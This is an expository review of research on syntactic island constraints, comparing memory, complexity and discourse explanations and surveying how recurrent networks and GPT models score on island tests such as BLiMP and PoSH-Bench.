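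According to Hoot and Ebert (2023), the many later studies have largely found no relationship between memory capacity and island effects either. This makes it hard to defend the simple version of the capacity account, in which people with more memory find islands less bad. These results don't rule out an overload that affects everyone equally, or interference that the memory tests don't measure.

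### What processing load means for a model

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for an easy word as for a difficult one, so it has no comparable effort to measure. For a model, "overload" can mean only that information about the filler fails to affect a prediction when it should.

How processing difficulty might arise in a language model depends on the model's design. A recurrent network's running summary has a fixed size, so later words can overwrite information about earlier ones. Kluender's account of limited storage therefore suits recurrent networks better than the interference account does. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier word in its context, so a filler ten words back presents no storage problem. But it has to select the relevant words by how well they match what it is computing, and similar words can compete, so the interference account suits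 it better.

Distance alone had little effect on the two recurrent networks that Wilcox and colleagues tested in 2018. A year later, Wilcox and colleagues also tested depth, with up to four extra clauses between filler and gap, as in this shorter example:

- I know who the gardener said the butler believed you insulted __ at the party.

In the larger network, the link between filler and gap was no weaker after four extra clauses than after none. In the smaller one, it weakened significantly after three extra clauses when the gap was a direct object, and after two when the gap followed "to". But the island sentences in these tests were much shallower than these, and the link still weakened in many of them.

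Another experiment varied where the filler stood in the sentence:

- The fact that the mayor knows who the thief shot __ shocked the jury.
- \*The fact that the mayor knows who the thief shot the clerk shocked __ during the trial.

In the second sentence, "who" belongs to a clause inside the subject and can't fill a gap in the main clause. Both networks linked "who" to the gap much less strongly than in the first sentence. The few extra words probably didn't cause the difference, because both networks responded only weakly to distance and depth.

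### Complexity and word order

Chowdhury and Zamparelli's conclusion that networks react to complexity and word order, not to islands, came from comparing three kinds of sentence. Their networks processed questions that violate an island, together with yes-no questions and statements that have the same structure but break no rule. For a relative clause, the three might look like this:

- \*Who did Ben meet the girl who saw __?
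- Did Ben meet the girl who saw Anna?
- Ben met the girl who saw Anna.

They compared perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word, so lower values mean the network predicted the sentence better. The statements had lower perplexity than the island violations, which on its own would look like an island effect. But the yes-no questions had about as high a perplexity as the violations, even though they are grammatical.

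Without the yes-no questions as a control, a tester could easily mistake the difficulty of a complicated question for an island effect. Even with them, a whole-sentence average could hide an island penalty. The first two sentences above begin differently, and one has an object that the other lacks, so these differences could cancel out the penalty. The licensing interaction avoids this problem by comparing each sentence that has a filler with one that has the same complex clause but no filler.

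In their reply, Wilcox and colleagues also pointed to their wh-island items, which are equally complex in the good and bad versions:

- I know what Alex said that your friend devoured __ at the party.
- \*I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured __ at the party.

The two sentences have the same number of words and clauses, so greater complexity can't explain a weaker link in the second. The larger network linked filler and gap significantly less in the second sentence. In the smaller network, the difference between "that" and "whether" was not quite significant (*p* = 0.071 in the words after the gap and *p* = 0.052 over the whole clause). Its link was clearly weaker with "whether" only when compared with a clause that had neither word. On the whole-clause measure, "that" also weakened the link, although a "that" clause isn't an island. The smaller network's results therefore partly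 fit Chowdhury and Zamparelli's explanation.

The reply also applies to only one type of island. The complex noun phrase items compared "what the family bought __" with "who the family bought the painting that depicted __", which has an extra clause. Matching the sentences more closely helps, but a relative clause will always differ from an ordinary clause in some way, so testers also need evidence that the structure itself isn't hard for the model to process.

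### Whether other expectations survive

If complicated structure prevents any information from reaching the inside of an island, it should weaken every expectation that depends on an earlier word. The pronoun control from 2019 tests this. After "the actress", the strength of the gender expectation is:

$$G = S(\text{his}) - S(\text{her})$$

(For "the fireman", the two terms are swapped.) Wilcox and colleagues compared *G* in an ordinary clause and inside an island. With complex noun phrases, for example, they compared "The actress said they saw her performance" with "The actress said they saw the exhibit that featured her performance".

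They had a precedent in research on people. After "Her manager revealed that ...", readers expect to find out who "her" refers to. A 2014 reading experiment by Masaya Yoshida and colleagues found that this expectation continues into islands, even though readers can't put a gap there.

The networks showed a similar separation. *G* was not significantly smaller inside the island for either network in any of the six island types. But the link between filler and gap fell significantly in both networks for wh-islands, adjuncts, complex noun phrases and coordination. For subjects, it fell significantly only in the smaller network, and for subject clauses it did so in neither.

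The networks' failure on subject clauses also counts against the complexity explanation. Phrases like "who for the seniors to defeat __ will be trivial" are hard for people to read, so a network that responded only to difficulty should have shown a weak link between filler and gap there. But the networks still treated the gap as a possible place for the filler, though the short distance between the two in these items may have helped.

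The gender control rules out a complete block on information, but a gender expectation may be too easy to preserve. A model can predict "her" from an earlier mention of an actress, without working out the structure of the sentence. To link a filler to a gap, it has to track both that the filler still lacks a place and that a verb lacks an object. A moderately confusing structure could disrupt this linking without affecting the gender prediction. Ross's left-dislocation sentences are therefore a useful second control.

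Testers should also compare what proportion of each expectation remains inside the island. Suppose *G* is 4 bits in an ordinary clause and 3.8 inside the island, while the licensing interaction falls from 9 bits to 1.5. Then 95% of the gender expectation remains, but only 17% of the link between filler and gap. Reporting these proportions is more informative than reporting that one fall was significant and the other wasn't.

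### Whether the gap expectation returns

An island blocks a filler only while the island lasts. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether models start to expect a gap again afterwards, using sentences like these:

- \*I know who the count that insulted __ on the terrace talked with the hostess.
- I know who the count that insulted the hostess talked with __ on the terrace.

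In the first sentence, the gap is inside a relative clause. In the second, the relative clause is complete and the gap comes later, in the main clause. Ross made the same comparison for subject clauses with his pair about the nurse and the hat.

The test is especially informative for recurrent networks because they can't look back at the filler. Any information about it that they use after the island must have stayed in their internal state. If the link between filler and gap is weak inside the island but strong again after it, the network must have retained the filler throughout the island.

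Wilcox and colleagues generated 100 sentences for each condition from templates and tested two recurrent networks, a transformer, and a baseline that used only short word sequences. They measured the two halves of the licensing interaction separately. For sentences with a gap, they calculated how many bits more surprising the next words were without a filler than with one.

In the larger recurrent network, a missing filler raised surprisal by only about 1 bit when the gap was inside an island, but by 2 to 5 bits when the gap came after the island. This means the filler made the words following the gap about twice as likely inside the island and 4 to 32 times as likely after it. The baseline showed no effect anywhere.

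In all three neural models, the effect remained smaller after an island than in a sentence without one. It recovered significantly in all three after relative clauses, but only in the larger recurrent network after adjuncts.

The other half of the interaction, the extra surprisal at an object after a filler, was even weaker. It returned significantly only in the larger recurrent network after a relative clause. So the models allowed a gap after an island, but mostly didn't regain the full expectation of one.

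A further experiment put one gap inside the island and another after it. If a model doesn't link the filler to the first gap, the filler should still be available for the second. Both recurrent networks behaved this way in sentences with a gap, but the transformer did so only for relative clauses. The adjunct items are hard to interpret because the first gap in a sentence like "I know who, after insulting __, the count talked with __" is parasitic and therefore acceptable, so a model that allowed both gaps would also be right.

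These models date from 2019 or earlier, and the recovery test means something different for a transformer. A transformer can attend directly to the filler from any later word. Recovery therefore shows that the filler was available in principle, but interference might still have prevented the model from retrieving it inside the relative clause.

The position of the gap creates another difficulty. A model may assign a low probability to a gap inside the count's relative clause because the main verb hasn't appeared yet and a better place for the gap is still to come. By the time the model reaches "talked with", few other places remain, so the probability could rise even if the model has learned nothing about islands.

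### A set of controls

The following sentences apply these controls to relative clauses. As before, a tester would also write versions without the filler, without the gap and without either. The pronoun sentence needs versions with "her" and "his" instead, and an ordinary clause for comparison.

| Purpose | Sentence | Prediction if the model has learned the island |
|---|---|---|
| Long, deep dependency | I know who the baker said the guest thought the dog injured __ last night. | Strong link |
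| Island | \*I know who the baker chased the dog that injured __ last night. | Weak or absent link |
| Richer filler | \*I know which guest the baker chased the dog that injured __ last night. | Link still much weaker than in an ordinary clause |
| Other information | The actress chased the dog that injured her brother last night. | "Her" favoured over "his" as strongly as in an ordinary clause |
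| Gap after the island | I know who the dog that injured the baker chased __ last night. | Strong link |

The second and fifth sentences contain the same words, with seven words between the filler and the gap in each. In the second sentence, the object of the main verb comes before the gap, so there is no better place for the gap later in the sentence. If the link between filler and gap is strong in the fifth sentence but weak in the second, the difference cannot be due to distance, vocabulary or the model simply losing the filler.

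In the first sentence, the gap is two clauses below the filler's clause, one more than in the island sentence, and it is also farther from the filler. A strong link between filler and gap there shows that the model can handle greater depth. The richer filler should also be tested in an ordinary clause, because only a larger benefit inside the island would point to a problem with retrieval. The prediction is different for wh-islands, since people accept more of these sentences when the filler is "which guest".

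Even a model that passes every control may have learned only that gaps are rare in certain places. *Frequency effects in Subject Islands* attributes some human island effects to similar expectations about where gaps occur, partly because certain violations become more acceptable, and some fully acceptable, when people read them repeatedly. Liu, Winckel and colleagues combine frequency with memory and discourse in a broader attempt to explain islands without syntax. The controls can't easily separate frequency from grammar in a model, because the model would have to learn a grammatical rule from the same distribution of gaps.

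Human memory can also influence a model indirectly. If writers avoid certain sentences because readers struggle with them, those sentences will be missing from the training text. A model can then learn to treat them as impossible even if it has no memory limit of its own. Its success on an island test would reflect a real restriction on its predictions, but wouldn't settle whether people reject the same sentences because of grammar or memory.

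## Telling an island effect from discourse factors

A model could pass every test for memory and complexity and still be responding to something other than syntax. Like Kiparsky's questions with "allege" and "confirm", these two from Cartner and colleagues differ only in the verb:

- Who did Nora say that Marcus visited __?
- \*Who did Nora rejoice that Marcus visited __?

In a 1973 doctoral thesis, Nomi Erteschik-Shir explained such contrasts in terms of discourse. A speaker can use "Nora said that Marcus visited his mother" to tell someone about the visit. A speaker who says "Nora rejoiced that Marcus visited his mother" takes the visit for granted and reports Nora's reaction, so the clause about the visit is backgrounded. On this account, the more a phrase's content is backgrounded, the harder it is to extract anything from the phrase.

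The pair can't establish the account by itself. People seldom use "rejoice" with a clause, and Liu, Ryskin, Futrell and Gibson reported in 2019 that people rate such questions higher when the verb often takes a clause. Namboodiripad, Bisnath and colleagues (2021), in *Backgroundedness measures predict island status of non-finite adjuncts in English*, mention that the same work also tested these questions in a factorial design. The separate effects of the verb and the long dependency accounted for the whole drop in ratings, so the clause after "rejoice" may not be an island at all.

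### Two discourse accounts

In Adele Goldberg's version, backgrounded constructions are islands. Questions, relative clauses and topicalisation all make the filler prominent, so they clash with a backgrounded phrase that contains the gap. The clash varies in strength because a phrase can be more or less backgrounded.

In *Extraction from subjects* (2020), Abeillé, Hemforth and colleagues proposed a narrower rule, that a focused phrase shouldn't be part of a backgrounded one. The focus of a sentence is the part that supplies or requests new information. The rule applies to questions, where the filler is the focus, and to clefts such as "It was that car that Anna bought __", which single out one thing from a set of alternatives. It doesn't apply to relative clauses, whose filler needn't be the focus because the clause only adds a property to something, or to topicalisation, whose filler is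 usually already under discussion.

The two versions make different predictions about subjects. Speakers usually make the subject something they are already talking about and put new information later. Abeillé and colleagues illustrate this with replies to "The football player liked the color of the car." A listener can object, "No, the size of the car", but "No, the baseball player" sounds odd unless the speaker stressed the subject.

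| Gap inside a backgrounded subject | Grammatical account | Goldberg's account | Abeillé and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cleft | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Relative clause | Bad | Bad | Acceptable |
| Topicalisation | Bad | Bad | Acceptable |

Questions about a whole subject, such as "Which car delighted the football player?", are acceptable. The narrower rule allows them because the filler isn't part of a larger backgrounded phrase. Goldberg also has to assume that the subject as a whole is the main topic and isn't backgrounded, although its parts are.

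In the table, Goldberg's account makes the same predictions as the grammatical one. To tell them apart, we need to know how backgrounded each phrase is, and inferring that from the failed extraction would be circular.

### Measuring backgroundedness

The usual measure relies on negation. When a speaker negates a sentence, the negation affects what the sentence asserts but leaves backgrounded content alone. Cuneo, Graves and colleagues (2025), in *For GPT-4 as with Humans*, give these examples:

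- She didn't learn about the Civil War while reading the news.
- She didn't learn about the Civil War by reading the news.

People read one of the sentences, assume it is true, and say how likely it is that she read the news. They tend to answer that she probably did if the sentence has "while" and that she probably didn't if it has "by", so the "while" phrase is more backgrounded. As the account predicts, people also give lower ratings to "Who did the custodian unlock the door while admitting __?" than to the same question with "by". Both gaps are in adjuncts without a finite verb, so a rule that bans all extraction from adjuncts can't explain the difference.

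Nicole Cuneo and Goldberg applied the test on a large scale in *The discourse functions of grammatical constructions explain an enduring syntactic puzzle* (2023). They started with 144 ordinary sentences from ten constructions, including relative clauses, adjuncts and clauses after various verbs. From each sentence they made a plain question, a question with a phrase like "which book", and a relative clause. Of the 680 participants, some judged the negated sentences on a five-point scale, and others rated either the ordinary sentences or the versions with gaps.

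The more backgrounded a phrase was, the lower people rated extraction from it. Backgroundedness had much less effect on ratings of the ordinary sentences, so the backgrounded sentences weren't simply odd to begin with. The overall result was the same when people instead chose between two sentences for a given discourse. Verb frequency also explained some of the variation among clauses after verbs, but backgroundedness still had an effect when the analysis included frequency.

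One exception was the construction in "Who did Marcus write __ a letter?" Many speakers dislike it, but the negation test provided no evidence that the recipient was backgrounded.

### Whether backgroundedness is the cause

Shota Momma and Brian Dillon accepted the correlation but disputed the explanation in a 2023 reply, *Discourse factors do not explain islands*. The constructions differ in structure as well as in discourse function. If the structure of relative clauses makes extraction bad, and relative clauses also carry backgrounded content, the two measures will correlate even though neither affects the other. Momma and Dillon proposed that two yes-or-no features could account for the ratings: whether the phrase is an adjunct, and whether the sentence describes more than one event.

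Goldberg, Cuneo and Fergus (2024), in *Addressing a challenge to the Backgroundedness account of islands*, objected that these features merely encoded which sentences were islands. For example, Momma and Dillon didn't count an adjunct as an adjunct if it contained a parasitic gap, so their coding predicted that those sentences would be acceptable. Goldberg and colleagues asked 98 people whether each of the 144 sentences described one event or several, then repeated the analysis with their answers. Backgroundedness still predicted the ratings of sentences with gaps (*p* = 0.007), while the number of events did not (*p* = 0.74).

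In a separate analysis, adjunct status wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.12), but this is weak evidence that it has no effect. The estimate was −1.44 with a standard error of about 0.93, so the data are compatible with a large effect or none. The analysis included only eight types of construction, which makes the effect of a construction's structure hard to separate from that of its typical function.

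An experiment that changes the discourse and keeps the sentence the same gives better evidence. Goldberg and colleagues describe one by Lu, Pan and Degen, who asked people to rate "Then who did Sam whisper that Chris met with __?" after one of two contexts:

- Sam didn't WHISPER that Chris met with the lawyer.
- Sam didn't whisper that Chris met with the LAWYER.

Capitals mark stress. Ratings were higher after the second context, which makes the lawyer prominent. Since the question is the same in both cases, neither its structure nor the frequency of "whisper" can explain the difference.

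Goldberg and colleagues then used the method on the construction that hadn't fitted. People rated questions like "Then who did Marcus write __ a letter?" after a sentence that either stressed the recipient with capitals or stressed nothing. In data from 85 people, stressing the recipient raised the average rating from 41.1 to 53.0. Stress made no significant difference to ratings of the other questions in the experiment, so people weren't just giving higher ratings whenever they saw capitals.

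These results show that context affects acceptability, but stress may do more than change what is backgrounded. Readers can also use the stress on "her" in "Marcus didn't write HER a letter" to work out which role "who" will play, which makes the gap easier to find. The bad comparison questions contained errors unrelated to finding a gap, such as "the power line fallen". A better comparison would be a question that has a hard-to-find gap but no backgrounded phrase. If stress helped that question just as much, the improvement would come from easier processing.

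### Questions and relative clauses in English and French

Abeillé and colleagues tested their own rule by comparing gaps in subjects and objects. They chose pairs of verbs such as "delight" and "love", which let the same phrase serve as subject or object while the situation stays nearly the same:

- The dealer sold a sportscar, of which the color __ delighted the baseball player.
- The dealer sold a sportscar, of which the baseball player loved the color __.

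In these sentences the preposition "of" moves to the front with "which". English speakers can also leave it behind, as in "which the baseball player loved the color of __", and linguists call this preposition stranding. In his question about the car hoods, Ross had already noticed that the choice matters when the phrase moves out of a subject.

The five experiments gave these results. The differences are in standard deviations, after an adjustment for how each person used the rating scale.

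| Experiment | People analysed | Preposition at the front | Preposition stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| English relative clauses | 61 | Subject better by 0.31 | Not tested |
| English relative clauses, repeated | 107 | Subject better by 0.15 | Object better by 0.39 |
| English questions | 60 | Object better by 0.32 | Object better by 1.13 |
| French relative clauses | 48 | Subject better by 0.15 (*p* = 0.06) | Not possible in French |
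| French questions | 47 | Object better by 0.49 | Not possible in French |

In both languages, when the preposition was at the front, extraction from subjects did worse than extraction from objects in questions but not in relative clauses. The focus rule predicts this pattern. A general ban on extraction from subjects predicts a penalty in both constructions, and an account based only on distance predicts an advantage for subjects in both, because the filler is closer to a gap in the subject. An earlier Italian study found the same difference between questions and relative clauses.

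The results for stranded prepositions don't fit the rule, since extraction from subjects did worse in relative clauses too. Abeillé and colleagues attribute this to processing. After "of which", readers can expect a noun like "color" that takes an "of" phrase, but "which" alone gives them little information about where the gap will be. English speakers also rarely strand a preposition before the verb, so readers don't expect it there. This is plausible, but the discourse account then has to be combined with a second account to explain one of the main English patterns.

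### The same question with a factorial design

Cartner and colleagues argued that comparing subjects and objects directly can hide an island effect. People generally prefer relative clauses with a subject gap ("the reporter who __ attacked the senator") to those with an object gap ("the reporter who the senator attacked __"). This preference could raise the ratings of gaps inside subjects and cancel the island penalty.

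They ran three experiments, one each on questions, relative clauses and topicalisation, with 72 people and 36 sets of sentences in each. All the sentences with a gap inside a subject or object had stranded prepositions, as in these questions:

- Which crime did Stephanie explain the investigator of __ had already questioned the driver?
- Which car did Stephanie explain the investigator had already questioned the driver of __?

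For each position, they also measured the cost of a longer phrase without a gap ("the investigator of the crime") and the cost of extracting a whole simple phrase ("Which investigator did Stephanie explain __ had already questioned the driver?"). They subtracted both costs from the total drop in rating. The subject-island effect is the amount left over for subjects minus the amount left over for objects. These ratings are invented:

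| Position | Plain statement | Longer phrase, no gap | Whole phrase extracted | Part of phrase extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Object | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

For subjects, the total drop is 2.5 points. The separate drops account for 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 of this, leaving 1.7. For objects, the total drop is also 2.5, but the separate drops account for 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8, leaving 0.7. The island effect is therefore 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0, even though the two sentences with a gap inside the phrase have the same rating.

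All three constructions showed an effect in the expected direction. The estimated extra penalty for subjects, measured as a difference in log-odds, was 0.94 in questions (95% interval 0.32 to 1.54), 0.58 in relative clauses (0 to 1.17) and 1.24 in topicalisation (0.59 to 1.90). The focus rule predicts a penalty only in questions. Topicalisation is the clearest problem for it, because the filler is old information but the estimated penalty was the largest of the three.

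The evidence from relative clauses is weaker, since the interval reaches zero. In both relative clauses and topicalisation, the larger drop for subjects could also come from the limits of the rating scale. Gaps inside subjects and objects had about equally low raw ratings, as in the invented example. If both were close to the lowest rating people were willing to give, subjects would appear to lose more because extracting a whole subject started from a higher rating. The statistical model allows for uneven use of the scale, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

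### What the two sides still dispute

The two studies agree that relative clauses with a stranded preposition are less acceptable when the gap is inside the subject, but they disagree about which kind of sentence is a fair test. Cartner and colleagues prefer stranding because it is normal in speech and the leftover preposition shows exactly where the gap is. They also doubt that processing explains the penalty, because sentences with parasitic gaps inside subjects are acceptable even though the extra gap should make them harder to process.

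Abeillé and colleagues' finding about prepositions at the front still needs an explanation. Some linguists have proposed that in such sentences "of which" is a loosely connected topic at the front, not something extracted from the subject. If so, the sentences don't test islands. Abeillé and colleagues had offered evidence from French against this analysis. If "of which" were such a topic, the subject should be able to contain a possessive, as in the rough French equivalent of "a car of which its color delights Marie", but standard French doesn't allow that.

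Their first experiment also included a partial control for the general preference for subjects. It compared "of which the color", where only part of the phrase moves, with "the color of which", where the whole phrase moves, and found the same advantage for subjects in both. Moving only part of the phrase therefore added no penalty for subjects. Cartner and colleagues reply that "the color of which" is a poor baseline because it is a literary construction with its own restrictions.

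Another objection concerns focus without extraction. In "Who thinks the joke about what is funny?", the speaker uses "what" inside a subject to ask for new information, yet the question is acceptable. Winckel and colleagues, including Abeillé, responded in 2025 by limiting the rule to extracted phrases. Cartner and colleagues point out that the rule then loses much of its appeal, which was that it explained islands without mentioning extraction. The pronouns that rescue Ross's island sentences raise a similar problem, since they don't obviously change what is focused or backgrounded.

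Cartner and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't contradict Goldberg's account. They didn't measure how backgrounded the subjects and objects in their sentences were, and if the subjects were more backgrounded in every construction, Goldberg would predict the same penalties. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the narrower focus rule than against the general idea that discourse affects islands.

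### Backgroundedness in GPT-4

In January 2025, Cuneo and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, both the negation test and the acceptability rating task. They used the 144 sentences from the human study and four constructions with gaps: plain questions, questions with "which" phrases, relative clauses and clefts. For each sentence, GPT-4 had to return a single number. One prompt asked it to rate a question such as "Who did Marcus write a letter?" from 1 to 7. Another told it to assume that Marcus didn't write her a letter, then asked, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether he did.

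GPT-4 showed the same pattern as people. The more backgrounded it judged a phrase to be, the lower it rated extraction from that phrase, and this relation was stronger than for the ordinary sentences (*p* = 0.004). This also held for newly written sentences, so GPT-4 wasn't just repeating ratings from its training text. Cuneo and colleagues report strong correlations with the human ratings but give no coefficients, so it's hard to say how close the match was.

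Testing new sentences doesn't resolve Momma and Dillon's objection. If structure and discourse function go together in English, they will also go together in any new set built from the same constructions. A model that had learned a purely structural restriction could show the same correlation.

A second experiment therefore varied whether the context emphasized a word. GPT-4 rated questions such as "Then who did Marcus write a letter?" after either "Marcus didn't write HER a letter" or the same sentence without capitals. For the 72 questions (half of the total) that had averaged below 6 without emphasis, emphasis raised ratings by 0.44 points on the seven-point scale.

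Cuneo and colleagues conclude that information structure has a causal influence on GPT-4's judgments. The experiment shows that something in the emphasised prompts raised the ratings, but those prompts differed from the others in several ways. They included an instruction to focus on the part in capitals, and the capitals also identified the role of "who", as they did for human readers. Selecting questions with low ratings in one condition also tends to exaggerate their improvement in the other, though probably not by much here, since GPT-4 ran at a setting that keeps its answers nearly constant.

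The study would be more convincing if it had also emphasised a different word, such as the verb, and included questions that are unacceptable for unrelated reasons. It got its ratings by prompting GPT-4, so they don't show whether backgroundedness affects the probabilities that the model assigns to words.

### A discourse test for a language model

With access to a model's probabilities, a tester can begin by putting the same island into several constructions. For subject islands, the sentences could begin like this:

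| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Question | I noticed which shop Anna said ... | I noticed that Anna said ... |
| Relative clause | I noticed the shop that Anna said ... | I noticed that Anna said ... |
| Topicalisation | That shop, Anna said ... | That day, Anna said ... |
| Cleft | It was that shop that Anna said ... | It was then that Anna said ... |

Each beginning continues with "the owner of __ insulted the guard before lunch" for a gap in the subject, or "the guard insulted the owner of __ before lunch" for a gap in the object. In the versions without a gap, "the bakery" follows "of". The tester calculates the licensing interaction for each position and checks how much smaller it is for the subject than for the object. Topicalisation is rare in writing, so the tester should first check that the model links the filler to a gap in the object.

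Sentences with the preposition at the front need a different measure because "The owner insulted the guard" is complete without a filler, so there is no visible gap to measure. The tester can compare "the shop of which the owner of the bakery insulted the guard" with a version that lacks "the shop of which". If the model predicts a gap after "owner", "of the bakery" should be more surprising when "of which" comes first.

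Next, the tester needs backgroundedness ratings from people who haven't seen the sentences with gaps. The negation test works for clauses and adjuncts. For subjects and objects, people can rate how natural a reply such as "No, the owner of the bakery" sounds. The most useful items differ in backgroundedness but share a structure, like the adjuncts with "by" and "while", because a correlation within one structure is harder to attribute to syntax than one across ten constructions. The analysis should also include the frequency of the verbs and prepositions.

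Finally, the tester varies the context. Ordinary wording is safer than capitals, which can distort a model's probabilities. For "Ben found out who Sam whispered that Chris insulted __ on Friday", the contexts could be:

- Sam whispered that Chris had insulted someone, and everyone wanted a name.
- Everyone knew that Chris had insulted someone, but Sam only whispered it.

The first context makes the insulted person prominent, and the second draws attention to the whispering. Both contexts should also precede the same sentence with "said" in place of "whispered", and the versions without a filler. If discourse explains the weak link after "whispered", the first context should strengthen that link more than it strengthens the link after "said". Strengthening both links equally would suggest that the context makes any gap of this kind easier to predict.

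| Result in the model | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| The link is weaker in subjects in all four constructions, even when subjects and objects are equally backgrounded, and context makes no difference | Grammatical |
| The link weakens in all four constructions in proportion to backgroundedness and recovers in a helpful context | Goldberg's |
| The link is weaker in subjects only in questions and clefts | Abeillé and colleagues' |
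| The link is weaker in subjects only when the preposition is stranded | Neither discourse account; the model may have learned where stranded prepositions usually occur |

Differences of degree don't decide between the accounts, even when a model's scores follow people's graded ratings as closely as Boguraev and Mahowald found for coordination, because a grammatical restriction can coexist with other influences on acceptability. For instance, a helpful context might restore a third of the lost link and leave the rest unexplained. The context may have been too weak to bring the phrase fully into the foreground, so the tester should repeat the backgroundedness ratings with the contexts included before attributing the rest to grammar.

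## How models score on each island type

Published studies rarely use all of these controls, and they score models in three different ways. In 2018 and 2019, Wilcox and colleagues measured licensing interactions in two recurrent networks. *BLiMP* compares the probabilities of whole sentences. Studies of newer commercial models usually ask the model which of two sentences is better.

### Early results that seem to conflict

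By 2019, Wilcox and colleagues had tested two recurrent networks on seven island types. The larger network was trained on about a billion words of English, and the smaller one on 90 million words of Wikipedia. They counted any significant fall in the licensing interaction as a success. By that criterion, the larger network succeeded on five types and the smaller one on six.

The results in *BLiMP* looked much worse. These are the average scores on its island pairs, where guessing gives 50%:

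| Model or group | Correct on island pairs |
|---|---|
| Model that sees only the four preceding words | 57.2% |
| Recurrent network | 46.6% |
| Transformer-XL, an early transformer | 48.4% |
| GPT-2 | 70.6% |
| Individual people | 84.9% |

GPT-2 did worse on islands than on any of the benchmark's other 11 areas of grammar. It scored 14 points below people on islands, twice the gap on the benchmark as a whole.

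Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained both the recurrent network in this table and the smaller network that Wilcox and colleagues tested. The two are apparently the same network. If so, it succeeded on six of seven islands in one test and scored slightly below chance in the other.

Both results can be right, because rare word sequences affect a pair score but cancel out in the licensing interaction. The test sentences also differed, and BLiMP's sentences have the flaws that *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* pointed out.

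### Where the newer scores come from

Scheinberg and colleagues report scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on all eight of BLiMP's island paradigms. They asked the models to choose the better sentence in each of the first 50 pairs of every paradigm, and presented each pair three times, once with the good sentence first, once with it second, and once in random order. With only 50 pairs, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

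*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* tests models on PoSH-Bench, which has 500 sentence pairs for each of three island types. It prompted GPT-5.4 to choose between the sentences in each pair and scored GPT-2 using the model's probabilities.

### Adjuncts

Adjuncts gave the clearest result in 2018. Wilcox and colleagues wrote 20 items and put the adjunct in two positions, as in these sentences modelled on theirs:

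- I know what the curator in the long green coat placed __ in the wrong room.
- \*I know what the visitor got angry after the curator placed __ in the wrong room.
- \*I know what, after the curator placed __ in the wrong room, the visitor got angry.

The link between filler and gap was significantly weaker in both bad sentences, in both networks, regardless of which words the researchers measured. The last sentence is especially useful because only four words separate the filler from the gap, compared with eight in the good sentence. If the networks only had trouble linking fillers to distant gaps, the link would have been stronger there than in the good sentence.

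GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both chose the acceptable sentence in 86.7% of BLiMP's adjunct trials. On PoSH-Bench, GPT-5.4 (2026) scored 96.4% and GPT-2 (2019) scored 97.4%, so GPT-5.4's high score doesn't show progress on these pairs.

### Embedded questions

In 2018, only the larger network linked filler and gap significantly less after "whether" than after "that". In 2019, Wilcox and colleagues compared "whether" only with clauses that had neither word. This test was easier to pass, so they could report an effect in both networks. The smaller network's total of six includes this 2019 result.

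Models' scores when prompted have risen considerably. On BLiMP's wh-island pairs, GPT-3.5 scored 66.7% and GPT-4o scored 86.7%. On PoSH-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 93.6%, compared with 93.2% for GPT-2.

The PoSH-Bench figures are weak evidence for this island, because even the four-word model solved these pairs, probably from the word "whether" alone. BLiMP instead contrasts sentences such as "What did Anna reveal she had repaired?" and "What did Anna reveal who had repaired?", so the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o doesn't depend on that cue.

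### Complex noun phrases

Wilcox and colleagues tested relative clauses in two positions in 2018, attached to an object or to a subject:

- \*I know who the family bought the painting that depicted __ last year.
- \*I know who the painting that depicted __ fetched a high price at auction.

They also wrote versions with "which" in place of "that". The link was significantly weaker than with ordinary gaps in seven of the eight comparisons, which covered two networks, two positions and two words. The exception was the larger network on sentences like the second one.

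Later results depend heavily on the test set. GPT-3.5 scored 63.3% and GPT-4o 68.0% on BLiMP's pairs, while GPT-2 scored 94.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 96.4% on PoSH-Bench. GPT-2 is far weaker than GPT-4o in almost every other respect, so the gap between GPT-4o's and GPT-5.4's scores must come largely from the sentences or the scoring method rather than from improvement in the models.

The bad sentences themselves suggest one reason:

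- \*What did Ruth who helped __ like the girl? (PoSH-Bench)
- \*Who did Ben annoy the driver who hired __? (BLiMP's pattern)

The first sentence has two verbs side by side, "helped like", an obvious error even to a reader who ignores the question word. The second has no error that obvious, so to reject it a model has to detect that "who" at the front can't supply the missing object of "hired".

All these scores concern relative clauses, not clauses after nouns like "claim".

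### Left branches

In an ordinary object position, the 2019 networks typically had a licensing interaction of about 4 bits. The interaction was strong in "I know what color car you bought __ last week" and fell significantly in "I know what color you bought __ car last week" (*p* < 0.001 for the larger network, *p* < 0.05 for the smaller one).

The left branch island is now the easiest island in BLiMP, at least in simple questions. GPT-3.5 preferred the grammatical sentence in 97.3% of pairs like "Whose coat did Anna borrow?" and "Whose did Anna borrow coat?", and GPT-4o in 99.3%. Both models scored lower on echo-question pairs, at 78.0% and 92.0% respectively. The grammatical sentence in those pairs, such as "Anna would borrow which coat?", is unusual outside conversation, which could make a model less likely to choose it.

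Even the 99.3% may show only that GPT-4o rejected the sequence "borrow coat", which is odd with or without a filler.

### Coordination

Wilcox and colleagues described coordination as only gradiently learned. In both networks, the link was significantly weaker in "I know what the man bought the painting and __ at the antique shop" than in the version without "the painting and", but in the larger network it was still well above zero. People reject the coordinated sentence outright, and Wilcox and colleagues called the networks' behaviour strikingly unlike human judgments.

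On BLiMP's two coordination paradigms, GPT-4o chose correctly in 92.0% of trials when the bad sentence lacked a whole conjunct before "and", and in 93.3% when the bad sentence separated "what" from "hats". GPT-3.5 scored 90.7% and 84.0% respectively.

*Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) added exercises about the structure of language to ordinary next-word prediction. In one set-up, this raised the score on the second paradigm by 23.2 points, but lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on a paradigm that tests long-distance gaps outside islands. The exercises may therefore have taught the model to keep "what" and "hats" together without improving its handling of filler-gap dependencies in general.

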